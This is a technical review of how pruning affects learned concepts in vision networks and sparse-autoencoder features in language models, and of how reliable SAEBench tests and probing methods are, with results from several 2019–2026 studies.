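Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, give the clearest evidence that the effect of pruning depends on the type of network. They applied one pruning procedure to two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2. After each round of pruning, they kept the trained weights and repeated the original training schedule. Their scores measure how much of a heatmap falls inside the outline of the object. As accuracy fell, these scores stayed the same or rose in the convolutional networks but mostly fell in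 the transformers, where only the scores for some kinds of heatmap stayed stable.

Light pruning improved both accuracy and heatmap scores in the two convolutional networks, at pruning levels of 15% for ResNet-18 and about 26% for ResNet-50. However, a heatmap that highlights the object does not show which concept the network found there. In one example, as pruning increased, a ResNet-50 identified a picture of a fish as a sturgeon, then a chameleon and finally a Komodo dragon, while the heatmaps increasingly emphasised the scaly texture and the pattern of a net.

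### Pruning chosen concepts

Ordinary pruning removes weights without regard to what they represent. Two newer methods let people prune according to concepts they choose. In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, Danek and Ramaswamy use pruning to remove a concept the network should not rely on. For example, many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a picture agency's watermark, and a network can learn to recognise cartons by the watermark.

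Their method, Concept-aware Network Pruning, starts by inserting an extra step after one layer of a trained VGG-16. This step rotates the layer's 512 activations into four groups of 128 and then rotates them back:

a′ = U₁U₁ᵀa + U₂U₂ᵀa + U₃U₃ᵀa + U₄U₄ᵀa

Here a is the list of activations and each U is a block of the rotation. When all four terms are included, a′ equals a, so the network's answers stay the same. The method chooses the rotation so that each group captures a different part of the evidence for the class. For cartons, one group responded to writing on the box and another to watermarks.

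Danek and Ramaswamy deleted the watermark term and then measured how much each unit still contributed to the network's answer. Units that had been used mainly for the watermark now contributed little, so they were among the first removed. They removed 5% of the units at a time, retraining the network a little between rounds, until 80% were gone, and then removed the extra step.

They tested the method on telling cartons from dugongs, with a test set where watermarks were equally common in both classes. Over five runs, it was more accurate than the same pruning without the concept deletion. It also did better on dugongs with watermarks, the pictures most likely to mislead a network that relies on watermarks. Losing a concept can therefore improve accuracy, even though it would count as a loss of interpretability if interpretability were measured by the number of detectors.

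The method did not clearly help with crates and packets, which are much harder to tell apart. Even before pruning, the network correctly classified only about 60% of the packets with watermarks, so it seems to have relied heavily on the watermark. Danek and Ramaswamy suspect that the network relearned the concept in other directions during retraining. Finding the four groups again after every round could prevent this, but it required too much computation for their experiments. They also warn that the method has trouble separating features that occur in the same place, such as blond hair and light skin.

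In *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026) choose which concepts to keep before they prune the network. A security camera, for instance, may need to recognise people but not animals. Their method fits a decision tree for each chosen concept, which yields rules such as "if unit 12 is at most 1.65 and unit 543 is at most 3.21, the picture shows a horse". It then removes every unit in the analysed layers that appears in none of the rules.

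A test of the method on a VGG-19, with ten broad classes such as "bird" and "truck" as the concepts, reportedly produced much smaller networks with acceptable accuracy. The method selects units that help detect these concepts, so the result does not show that pruning generally preserves concepts. Concepts outside the list can disappear without affecting the test.

### Why the results differ

The studies of ordinary pruning differ in nearly every part of their design:

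| Network and task | What pruning removed | Weights at the start of retraining | Score | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | individual weights | values from early in training | number of concept detectors | holds as long as accuracy does |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | individual weights, units or input connections | trained values | Machine Interpretability Score | no clear relation |
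| ResNet-18, ten classes | individual weights | original random values | visual judgement of CRAFT concepts | worse from 30%, accuracy holds |
| ResNet-50, birds | individual weights | original starting values | top concepts in a concept model | concepts change, accuracy falls |
| DeiT-III, ImageNet | individual weights | trained values | separation of classes by units | smaller than the effect of retraining |

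The choice of score alone could explain much of the disagreement. The number of detectors can stay the same while units exchange concepts, and it is little help in understanding how the network recognises parachutes in particular. CRAFT's pictures show combinations of units within one class, so they can change even if every detector survives.

The type of pruning matters because some scores count detectors while others average over units. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 60 of which are detectors for different concepts. Removing half the units at random would leave about 30 detectors, halving the count. An average over units would hardly change, since about 60% of the remaining units would still be detectors. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole units might give different results from theirs.

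Retraining a pruned network may preserve its old concepts if the remaining weights keep their trained values. Resetting those weights to earlier values leaves more room for new concepts. Frankle and Bau suggest that resetting might help a small network learn clear concepts of its own, but they did not compare the two procedures.

The easiest way to begin separating these causes would be to apply both Network Dissection and CRAFT to the same pruned ResNet-18 networks, with blinded raters judging the CRAFT concepts for all ten classes. If the number of detectors stayed steady while the CRAFT concepts became less clear, the choice of score would explain why Frankle and Bau's result conflicts with that of Suwal and colleagues. If both measures declined from 30% pruning onward, the cause would have to be the network, the data or the retraining.

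A fuller experiment would start from the same trained networks, both convolutional and transformer, and prune copies of each by removing either weights or whole units. Each pruned network would be retrained separately from its final trained weights, its weights from early in training, and its original random weights, and all the scores would be applied to each result. Unpruned copies would be retrained in the same three ways, several times each, to show how much the concepts change without pruning. Networks should be matched by accuracy as well as by pruning level, since a method that damages accuracy at 50% pruning may otherwise seem to damage concepts early.

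## Do a language model's features survive pruning when its performance does?

Most of a language model's features seem to survive pruning that barely affects its performance. But many also seem to survive pruning that ruins the model, so their survival is poor evidence that the model still works. In the main experiments, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained new sparse autoencoders on pruned models, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tested whether existing ones still work on pruned models.

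### The autoencoder and its reconstruction error

Let h be the list of a layer's activations for one token. The autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues trained compute

z = TopK( W_enc h + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If four features get the values 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and −0.5 and k is 2, then z = (3.1, 0, 2.2, 0). Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is 3.1 times the first direction plus 2.2 times the third, plus b_dec. The standard autoencoder instead uses ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, so its training also needs the penalty λ‖z‖₁.

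The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = variance of (h − ĥ) / variance of h

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. If the activations have a variance of 50 and the errors have a variance of 1.2, the FVU is 0.024. Some papers report the explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

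### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 0.1 and a weight of 0.3 on an input of typical size 2, and one weight has to go:

| Method | Score of the 0.5 weight | Score of the 0.3 weight | Weight removed | Squared error in the output |
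|---|---|---|---|---|
| magnitude | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.3 × 2)² = 0.36 |
| Wanda | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.0025 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the larger weight, although that weight hardly affects the output, and its error is 144 times as large.

Wanda needs sample text to measure the inputs, and Borobia and colleagues used 300,000 tokens. It compares weights only within a row of the weight matrix, which holds the weights that feed the same output, so every row loses the same share of its weights. Borobia and colleagues' version of magnitude pruning applies one cut-off to the whole model, so some layers can lose far more weights than others.

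A third method, SparseGPT, also accounts for how inputs vary together. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.3 and −0.3 on two inputs that are always equal, and a weight of 0.2 on an unrelated input. All three inputs average zero and have a typical size of 1. The contributions of the equal inputs always cancel, so removing both of their weights causes no error. Wanda scores each weight separately, so if it were set to remove two of the three, it would remove the 0.2 and one of the others, for an average squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

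Neither Borobia and colleagues nor Gupte and colleagues retrained their models after pruning. Most of the image networks in the previous section were retrained, which is probably one reason they kept their accuracy at much higher pruning levels.

### Feature survival and perplexity

Borobia and colleagues pruned three small language models, Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, by up to 60%. They trained three to five autoencoders, from different random starts, on a middle layer of each original and pruned model. Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as the layer has activations (9,216 for Gemma 3), and 64 are active at a time.

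A feature counted as surviving if its direction and the closest direction in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a close match in a space with more than 1,000 dimensions because random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity before and after | Surviving features |
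|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude, 20% | 64 → 94 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 20% | 64 → 286 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 51% |
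| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 71% |

In Gemma 2 and Llama, Wanda preserved both features and performance better than magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3, at a pruning level of 30%, Wanda preserved more features (66.9%, against 52.1% for magnitude pruning) but performance was worse, with a perplexity of 822 against 333. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently outperformed magnitude pruning across all models, but in their own results for Gemma 3, Wanda had higher perplexity at 20%, 30% and 40%. Its perplexity was lower only from 50% onwards, when both versions were useless. The paper does not discuss this reversal. One possible cause is the row-by-row rule, which forces Wanda to remove weights even from rows where every weight matters.

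Comparisons between models also show that the loss of performance doesn't reliably indicate how many features survive. Magnitude pruning at 30% multiplied perplexity by a little over five in both Gemma models, but 52% of the features survived in Gemma 3 and only 21% in Gemma 2. In Llama, about half the features survived pruning that multiplied perplexity by 146. The Gemma 2 figures are less certain, because the unpruned model's perplexity of 410 is implausibly high. Borobia and colleagues suspect that the short passages they used partly caused this.

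### Good reconstruction in a broken model

Borobia and colleagues also applied autoencoders that Google had trained on the unpruned Gemma models to the pruned ones. In Gemma 3, the FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024 after Wanda removed 50% of the weights. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing autoencoders, at least at moderate pruning levels. But at 50%, the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it predicted the next token about as well as a random guess among 34,020 tokens. Magnitude pruning at 30% gave the same FVU with a perplexity about a hundred times lower.

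FVU can be low even when pruning has broken the model, because it measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the pruned model's own activations, not those of the original model. If pruning makes the activations for "Paris" look like the original activations for "Tokyo", the old autoencoder can still rebuild them accurately. The autoencoder also covers only one layer, so its FVU cannot reflect damage in later layers.

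A few very large activations may also account for most of the variance, in which case an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing much of the information the model uses. The ready-made autoencoder explains 99% of the variance in the unpruned Gemma 3 with about 11 active features. Borobia and colleagues' own autoencoders, which first rescale all activations to have equal variance, explain only 63% with 64 active features.

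An autoencoder's reconstruction can improve as the model gets worse. When Borobia and colleagues trained new autoencoders on Gemma 3 after Wanda pruning had removed 60% of its weights, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell from 0.367 to 0.241, although the model's perplexity was above 110,000. They suggest that pruning made the activations simpler. Reconstruction doesn't always improve, since in Llama the FVU rose from 0.356 to 0.487 after magnitude pruning at 50%.

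### What survival means when dictionaries differ

When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds (which set the random starting weights), only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. They also found that TopK autoencoders depend more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders. Borobia and colleagues used TopK, which may explain some of their mismatch, as may training on activations from only 1.5 million tokens of text.

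Borobia and colleagues take it as proof of a real pruning effect that survival rates at low pruning levels are 18 to 29 times higher than the match rate between seeds. But they compare the original and pruned models using the autoencoders from seed 0, so both dictionaries presumably started from the same random weights. Two training runs with the same starting weights and similar data may learn similar features, even if the model uses neither set. A survival rate of 67% would then show that pruning changed the activations too little to lead training to a very different dictionary, not that the pruned model still has 67% of the original's concepts. A fairer baseline would match the original dictionary from one seed with the pruned dictionary from another.

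The shared start may also explain the paper's most striking result, that rare features survive better than frequent ones. Borobia and colleagues sorted the features into five equal groups by how often they fire:

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
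| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the group that fired most rarely to the group that fired most often. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning easily disturbs frequent features because they encode generic information that depends on many shared weights, while rare features depend on a few specialised weights. They describe pruning as a kind of feature selection and advise checking how often an important feature fires before pruning the model.

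However, training changes a feature in a TopK autoencoder mainly when the feature is active, so a feature that rarely fires may stay close to its random starting direction. Two autoencoders with the same starting directions would then share many of their rare features, however much pruning had changed the model. This could explain why nearly two thirds of the rarest features "survived" in Gemma 3 pruned by 50% with Wanda, even though the model could no longer predict text. Borobia and colleagues did not check how far the rare features had moved from their starting directions, so they cannot rule this out.

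Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They removed one feature at a time, either from the 100 with the closest matches or from the 100 with the worst, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The averages for the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%. In the unpruned Gemma 3, for example, they were 0.695 and 0.696. The researchers conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its importance.

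The test may be too imprecise to support that conclusion. To remove a feature, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction misses more than a third of the variance, so it changes the output even when no feature is removed, and this probably accounts for most of the measured divergence. A common remedy is to add the reconstruction error back, so that only the removed feature affects the result. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this for several of its tests.

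### How much can pruning hurt an existing autoencoder?

Gupte and colleagues keep the autoencoder fixed and derive a limit on how much pruning can increase its reconstruction error. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input x into activations h = Wx. Pruning changes the matrix by ΔW, so the activations become

h′ = h + δ, where δ = ΔW x

Let f(h) be the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The derivation assumes that f responds smoothly, so that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. The new error is the distance from h′ to f(h′). Going from h′ to f(h′) by way of f(h) can't be shorter than going directly, so

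‖h′ − f(h′)‖ ≤ ‖h′ − f(h)‖ + ‖f(h) − f(h′)‖

On the right-hand side, ‖h′ − f(h)‖ is at most the old error plus the shift, ‖h − f(h)‖ + ‖δ‖. By the smoothness assumption, ‖f(h) − f(h′)‖ is at most L‖δ‖. Together these give

‖h′ − f(h′)‖ ≤ ‖h − f(h)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

The last step is to square both sides and average over many inputs. Let R be the autoencoder's average squared error before pruning, and let ε² be the average of ‖δ‖², which Gupte and colleagues call the perturbation energy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of the product of the two terms, so that

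average squared error after pruning ≤ R + (1 + L)² ε² + 2(1 + L) √(R ε²)

The right-hand side equals (√R + (1 + L)ε)². With R = 4, L = 1 and ε² = 1, the limit is 16. If a better pruning method reduced ε² to 0.25, the limit would be 9.

The perturbation energy can also be written as

ε² = tr( ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ )

Here Σ is a table of the average products of every pair of inputs, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. Changing a weight therefore has a larger effect if its input is usually large. Magnitude pruning in effect replaces Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all inputs as equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, which contains the average squared size of each input, and SparseGPT uses the whole table. In the example with two weights, the perturbation energies are 0.36 and 0.0025.

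The theory predicts that autoencoders should suffer most from magnitude pruning and least from SparseGPT, but it only sets a limit on the error, and the actual error can be far lower. Its smoothness assumption also fails for the autoencoders in Gupte and colleagues' main experiment, which come from Google's Gemma Scope collection. They use JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until it passes a threshold and then gives it its full value. A tiny shift in the activations can therefore cause a large change in the reconstruction, as it can with TopK.

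### Four tests from SAEBench

Gupte and colleagues pruned four models (Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B), mostly by 50%. They scored the autoencoders with four groups of tests from SAEBench, a collection of eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues assembled SAEBench because researchers had been judging autoencoders mainly on how well they reconstruct activations with few active features.

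The core tests measure reconstruction. Besides explained variance, they include the share of the model's loss that the reconstruction recovers:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_rebuilt) / (H_zero − H_normal)

H_normal is the model's usual loss, H_rebuilt is its loss when it runs on the rebuilt activations, and H_zero is its loss when the layer's activations are all zero. With losses of 2.0, 2.08 and 10.0, the score is 7.92 / 8 = 0.99.

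The absorption test measures how often a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one replaces it, so lower scores are better. For example, an autoencoder can use fewer active features by letting a "short" feature stand in for "starts with S" on the word "short". If "starts with S" fires on seven of ten words that start with S and more specific features cover the other three, absorption is 30%.

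Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training examples might include only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to guess the profession. Researchers remove the features most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. If the biased classifier's score on a balanced test rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier scores 90%, the SCR score is 15 / 30 = 0.5.

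Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a concept's features lowers accuracy on only that concept. In one of Gupte and colleagues' examples, removing the features for book reviews lowers accuracy on books by 30 points, on electronics by 5 and on home supplies by 1. The score is 30 minus the average of 5 and 1, or 27 points (0.27).

These are the averages over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B at a pruning level of 50%, with SCR and TPP each removing ten features:

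| Version | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| magnitude | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.984 | 0.863 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.847 | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

As predicted, magnitude pruning did the most damage on every score except absorption. It lowered the SCR score by 36% and the TPP score by 71%, while loss recovered fell by less than 3%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder still works for other purposes.

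The prediction failed for SparseGPT, which had the lowest perturbation energy but did worse than Wanda on explained variance and SCR. It also had lower perplexity than Wanda, 141 compared with 212. As in Gemma 3, the pruning method with better performance had worse results on most of the feature scores.

Loss recovered is misleading for a damaged model because it compares the autoencoder against the pruned model's own loss. If pruning raises that loss, H_normal, from 2.0 to 5.0, an autoencoder can still recover 99% of the difference between 5.0 and H_zero. Heap and colleagues dismiss the score for their randomised language models for a similar reason, which is that those models predict badly with either real or reconstructed activations.

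Absorption can be misleading too. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning lowered it from 0.172 to 0.076, which would normally count as a large improvement. SAEBench measures absorption only on words whose first letter a separate classifier can read from the model's activations. Pruning may have removed the difficult words from the test by making their first letters unreadable to the classifier.

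### Why are middle layers vulnerable?

Gupte and colleagues report that pruning hurts autoencoders most in the middle layers. Their results for Gemma 2 2B support this for some scores but not for others:

| Layers | SCR, magnitude | SCR, Wanda | Explained variance, magnitude | Explained variance, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early (0–8) | −34% | −13% | −6% | −2% |
| middle (9–17) | −57% | −21% | −11% | −3% |
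| late (18–25) | −18% | −4% | −13% | −1% |

With Wanda, the middle layers lost the most on both scores. With magnitude pruning, they lost the most on SCR, but the late layers lost slightly more explained variance and slightly more on TPP (83% compared with 79%). Magnitude pruning had the highest SCR score in layers 22 and 23, above even the unpruned model's, although Gupte and colleagues write that it was the worst method in all 26 layers.

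Perturbation energy was lowest in the middle layers, so it does not explain their weakness. With Wanda, it averaged 31.9 in early layers, 21.2 in middle layers and 26.5 in late layers. Gupte and colleagues suggest that errors from the early layers accumulate by the time they reach the middle ones. The limit they derived does not account for this accumulation, because it covers one weight matrix whose input stays the same. But the late layers receive errors from even more layers and suffered less on SCR. Gupte and colleagues think late layers may be protected because they work on finished representations, but acknowledge having no theoretical explanation.

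They used this idea to prune less in the earliest layers, where errors would pass through the most subsequent layers. Their schedule removes 20% of the weights in those layers, rises steadily to 60% by the middle of the network and stays there, for an average of 50%. Compared with removing 50% everywhere, the schedule improved performance, lowering perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They did not report SAEBench scores for it, so it is unknown whether it also protects the features.

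### How reliable are the tests?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, the tests on which pruning had its largest effects. Chanin repeated the tests five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. For TPP with ten features removed, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score. By Chanin's formula, two single measurements would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable, and the unpruned model's average TPP score in Gupte and colleagues' study is only 0.045. SCR varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.4%.

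Noise alone can't explain why magnitude pruning did so badly. Averaging over 26 layers removes much of it, and the SCR score in the middle layers fell by 0.17, several times the difference Chanin considers reliable. The more serious problem is that the tests may not measure how well an autoencoder recovers a model's features. Chanin created artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. TPP scores with ten features removed were unrelated to how well the autoencoders had recovered the known features. SCR did better, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but a perfect autoencoder still scored below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. On other versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

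Even a valid test of an autoencoder would be hard to interpret on a pruned model. Karvonen and colleagues note that their tests assume the model represents concepts such as professions well, which is less likely in small models. It is also less likely in a model that has lost half its weights. If the SCR score drops, the old autoencoder may no longer fit the activations, or the model may no longer represent professions clearly enough for any autoencoder to find them.

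Other popular tests miss obvious faults that SCR and TPP detect. Chanin took a working autoencoder and shuffled its dictionary, so that each feature fired at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and a test that trains classifiers on the features also missed the fault, because both depend only on when features fire.

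Heap and colleagues found that random language models had auto-interpretability scores close to those of trained ones, and that autoencoders often reconstructed their activations about as well. They offer two explanations. Text already has a sparse structure, since any one word or topic appears only occasionally, and random weights may preserve it. Random networks may also make their input sparser. In a small experiment on word vectors, an untrained network's outputs were easier to reconstruct from a few features than its inputs were. Heap and colleagues do not decide between the explanations, but both could apply to a heavily pruned model. An autoencoder could find interpretable features that come from the text and the architecture, even if the model retained little of what it had learned. The pruned GoogLeNets that had high interpretability scores but classified images at chance level may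 be a similar case.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders and also found that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on more practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives at the same sparsity but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and SCR. Larger dictionaries generally improved both reconstruction and auto-interpretability but made absorption and SCR worse for most types of autoencoder. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every possible activation could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature but would explain nothing about the model.

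## If a probe can read a concept from a network, does its performance depend on that concept?

A probe can sometimes read a concept from a network even though the network's performance does not depend on it. For example, probes can find where phrases begin and end in the language model BERT, but BERT predicts words just as well after researchers remove that information from its last layer. Removing part-of-speech information makes its predictions much worse. Probe accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, and some of that accuracy may come from the probe instead of the network.

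### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can be linear, or it can have hidden layers, which let it combine activations in more complicated ways. Hidden layers tend to make a probe more accurate, but its accuracy is then weaker evidence about the network. Suppose a layer only preserves which word the network was given. A flexible probe could learn from labelled examples that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun, and score well even if the network had never grouped words by part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a layer loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from that layer.

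Always choosing the simplest probe does not work, because the simplest possible probe gives every word the most common label. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a probing method is easy to game if it ignores the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a control task. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real part-of-speech task. If "dog" gets tag 17, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The score is then

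probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Despite its name, this has nothing to do with the class selectivity of units. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, the results were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

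The linear probe is 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the random tags, which gives a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random tags, so the gain on the real task may only reflect a greater capacity to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

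Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

### Does the control task measure only the probe?

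If some layers make memorising easier, accuracy on the control task depends on more than the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier, which puts the probing question into the model's input and trains only a prefix, a set of extra activations placed before the text.

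| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% |

All three methods did much worse on the control task when GPT-2's weights were random. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too flexible, or that the network makes individual words easy to recognise.

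The two checks give conflicting results for prompting. On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But on random GPT-2, it hardly beats always guessing the most common part of speech, which is right 12.6% of the time, so by this check it learns the least by itself. The control task shows how far memorised words could explain a score, while the random network shows how much of the score requires a trained model. A study that reports only one of them can't rule out the explanation that the other tests.

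### Do probe scores follow performance?

Language models learn to predict words without being taught grammar. The rediscovery hypothesis holds that a model that predicts well must have found linguistic structure anyway. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* by pruning weights. If grammar were only a by-product of having too many weights, pruning might remove it without hurting performance.

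They used a small version of RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words, and CoVe, the part of an English–German translation network that reads the English sentence. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained each model on its own task. They then trained new probes on each pruned model, without adjusting the model itself, to find parts of speech, named entities (such as people and places), types of phrase, and the grammatical tree of a sentence.

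Loss hardly rose until pruning had removed about 60% of the weights. In most cases, probe scores fell as loss rose, so Nikoulina and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis. Scores for parts of speech fell more slowly than scores for types of phrase. In CoVe, scores for parts of speech and named entities hardly fell, probably because the probes also received unpruned, pretrained word vectors.

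This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Heavy pruning damages many things at once, so grammar and performance could decline together even if neither depended on the other. But among the best CoVe models, none of the four probe scores was significantly related to loss, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.73. Nikoulina and colleagues think that these models contain more linguistic information than the probes need. They also tried minimum description length, which measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. By this measure, an even wider range of CoVe models showed no visible difference.

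Scores also approached their best earlier in training than performance did. RoBERTa's scores on grammatical tasks were close to their best after 30 to 60 passes through the training text, but the model did not reach its best performance until about 450.

Probes can also hide damage. Nikoulina and colleagues split words by how common they were in the language model's training text and in the probe's. For words that were common in the probe's training data, part-of-speech accuracy stayed almost constant until 40% of the weights had been pruned, even if those words were rare in the language model's training text. Accuracy fell more for words that were rare in the probe's training data. Pruning had apparently made the activations worse for all words, and the probe had compensated where it had enough training examples.

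In a possible counterexample to the hypothesis, Nikoulina and colleagues trained CoVe with an added penalty that pushed the similarity between nearby words' activations towards random values. Some of the resulting models had nearly the best translation loss but only mediocre scores when probed for grammatical trees. This suggests that the probed part of the network can lose much of this structure with little effect on translation loss. However, the second half of the translation network may have restored the structure, so the experiment does not prove that good translation is possible without it.

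Asking the model for a fact directly avoids the problem of a probe that learns the task, because the model has to produce the answer from information it can use. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, gave pruned versions of BERT and similar models sentences with a missing word, such as the name in a statement of fact, and gave larger models, including Vicuna-7B, benchmark questions. Accuracy fell little when they removed 10–30% of the weights and fell rapidly beyond 50%. But a wrong answer does not show that the model has lost the fact, since pruning may have damaged its ability to retrieve the fact or understand the question.

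### Concepts the task does not need

A network can also contain a concept that cannot help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They made similar versions in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

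They then probed these networks and compared them with networks trained on equally many ordinary pairs. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe accuracies were:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

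Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes did almost as well when the property was useless as when it was useful. Memorising words cannot explain this, because the test sentences used different verbs and nouns from the probe's training sentences.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text, where tense and number do matter. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense in the same kind of network dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for deleting information it doesn't need, and further experiments on artificial data showed that networks can retain a property even when it is pure noise with respect to the task.

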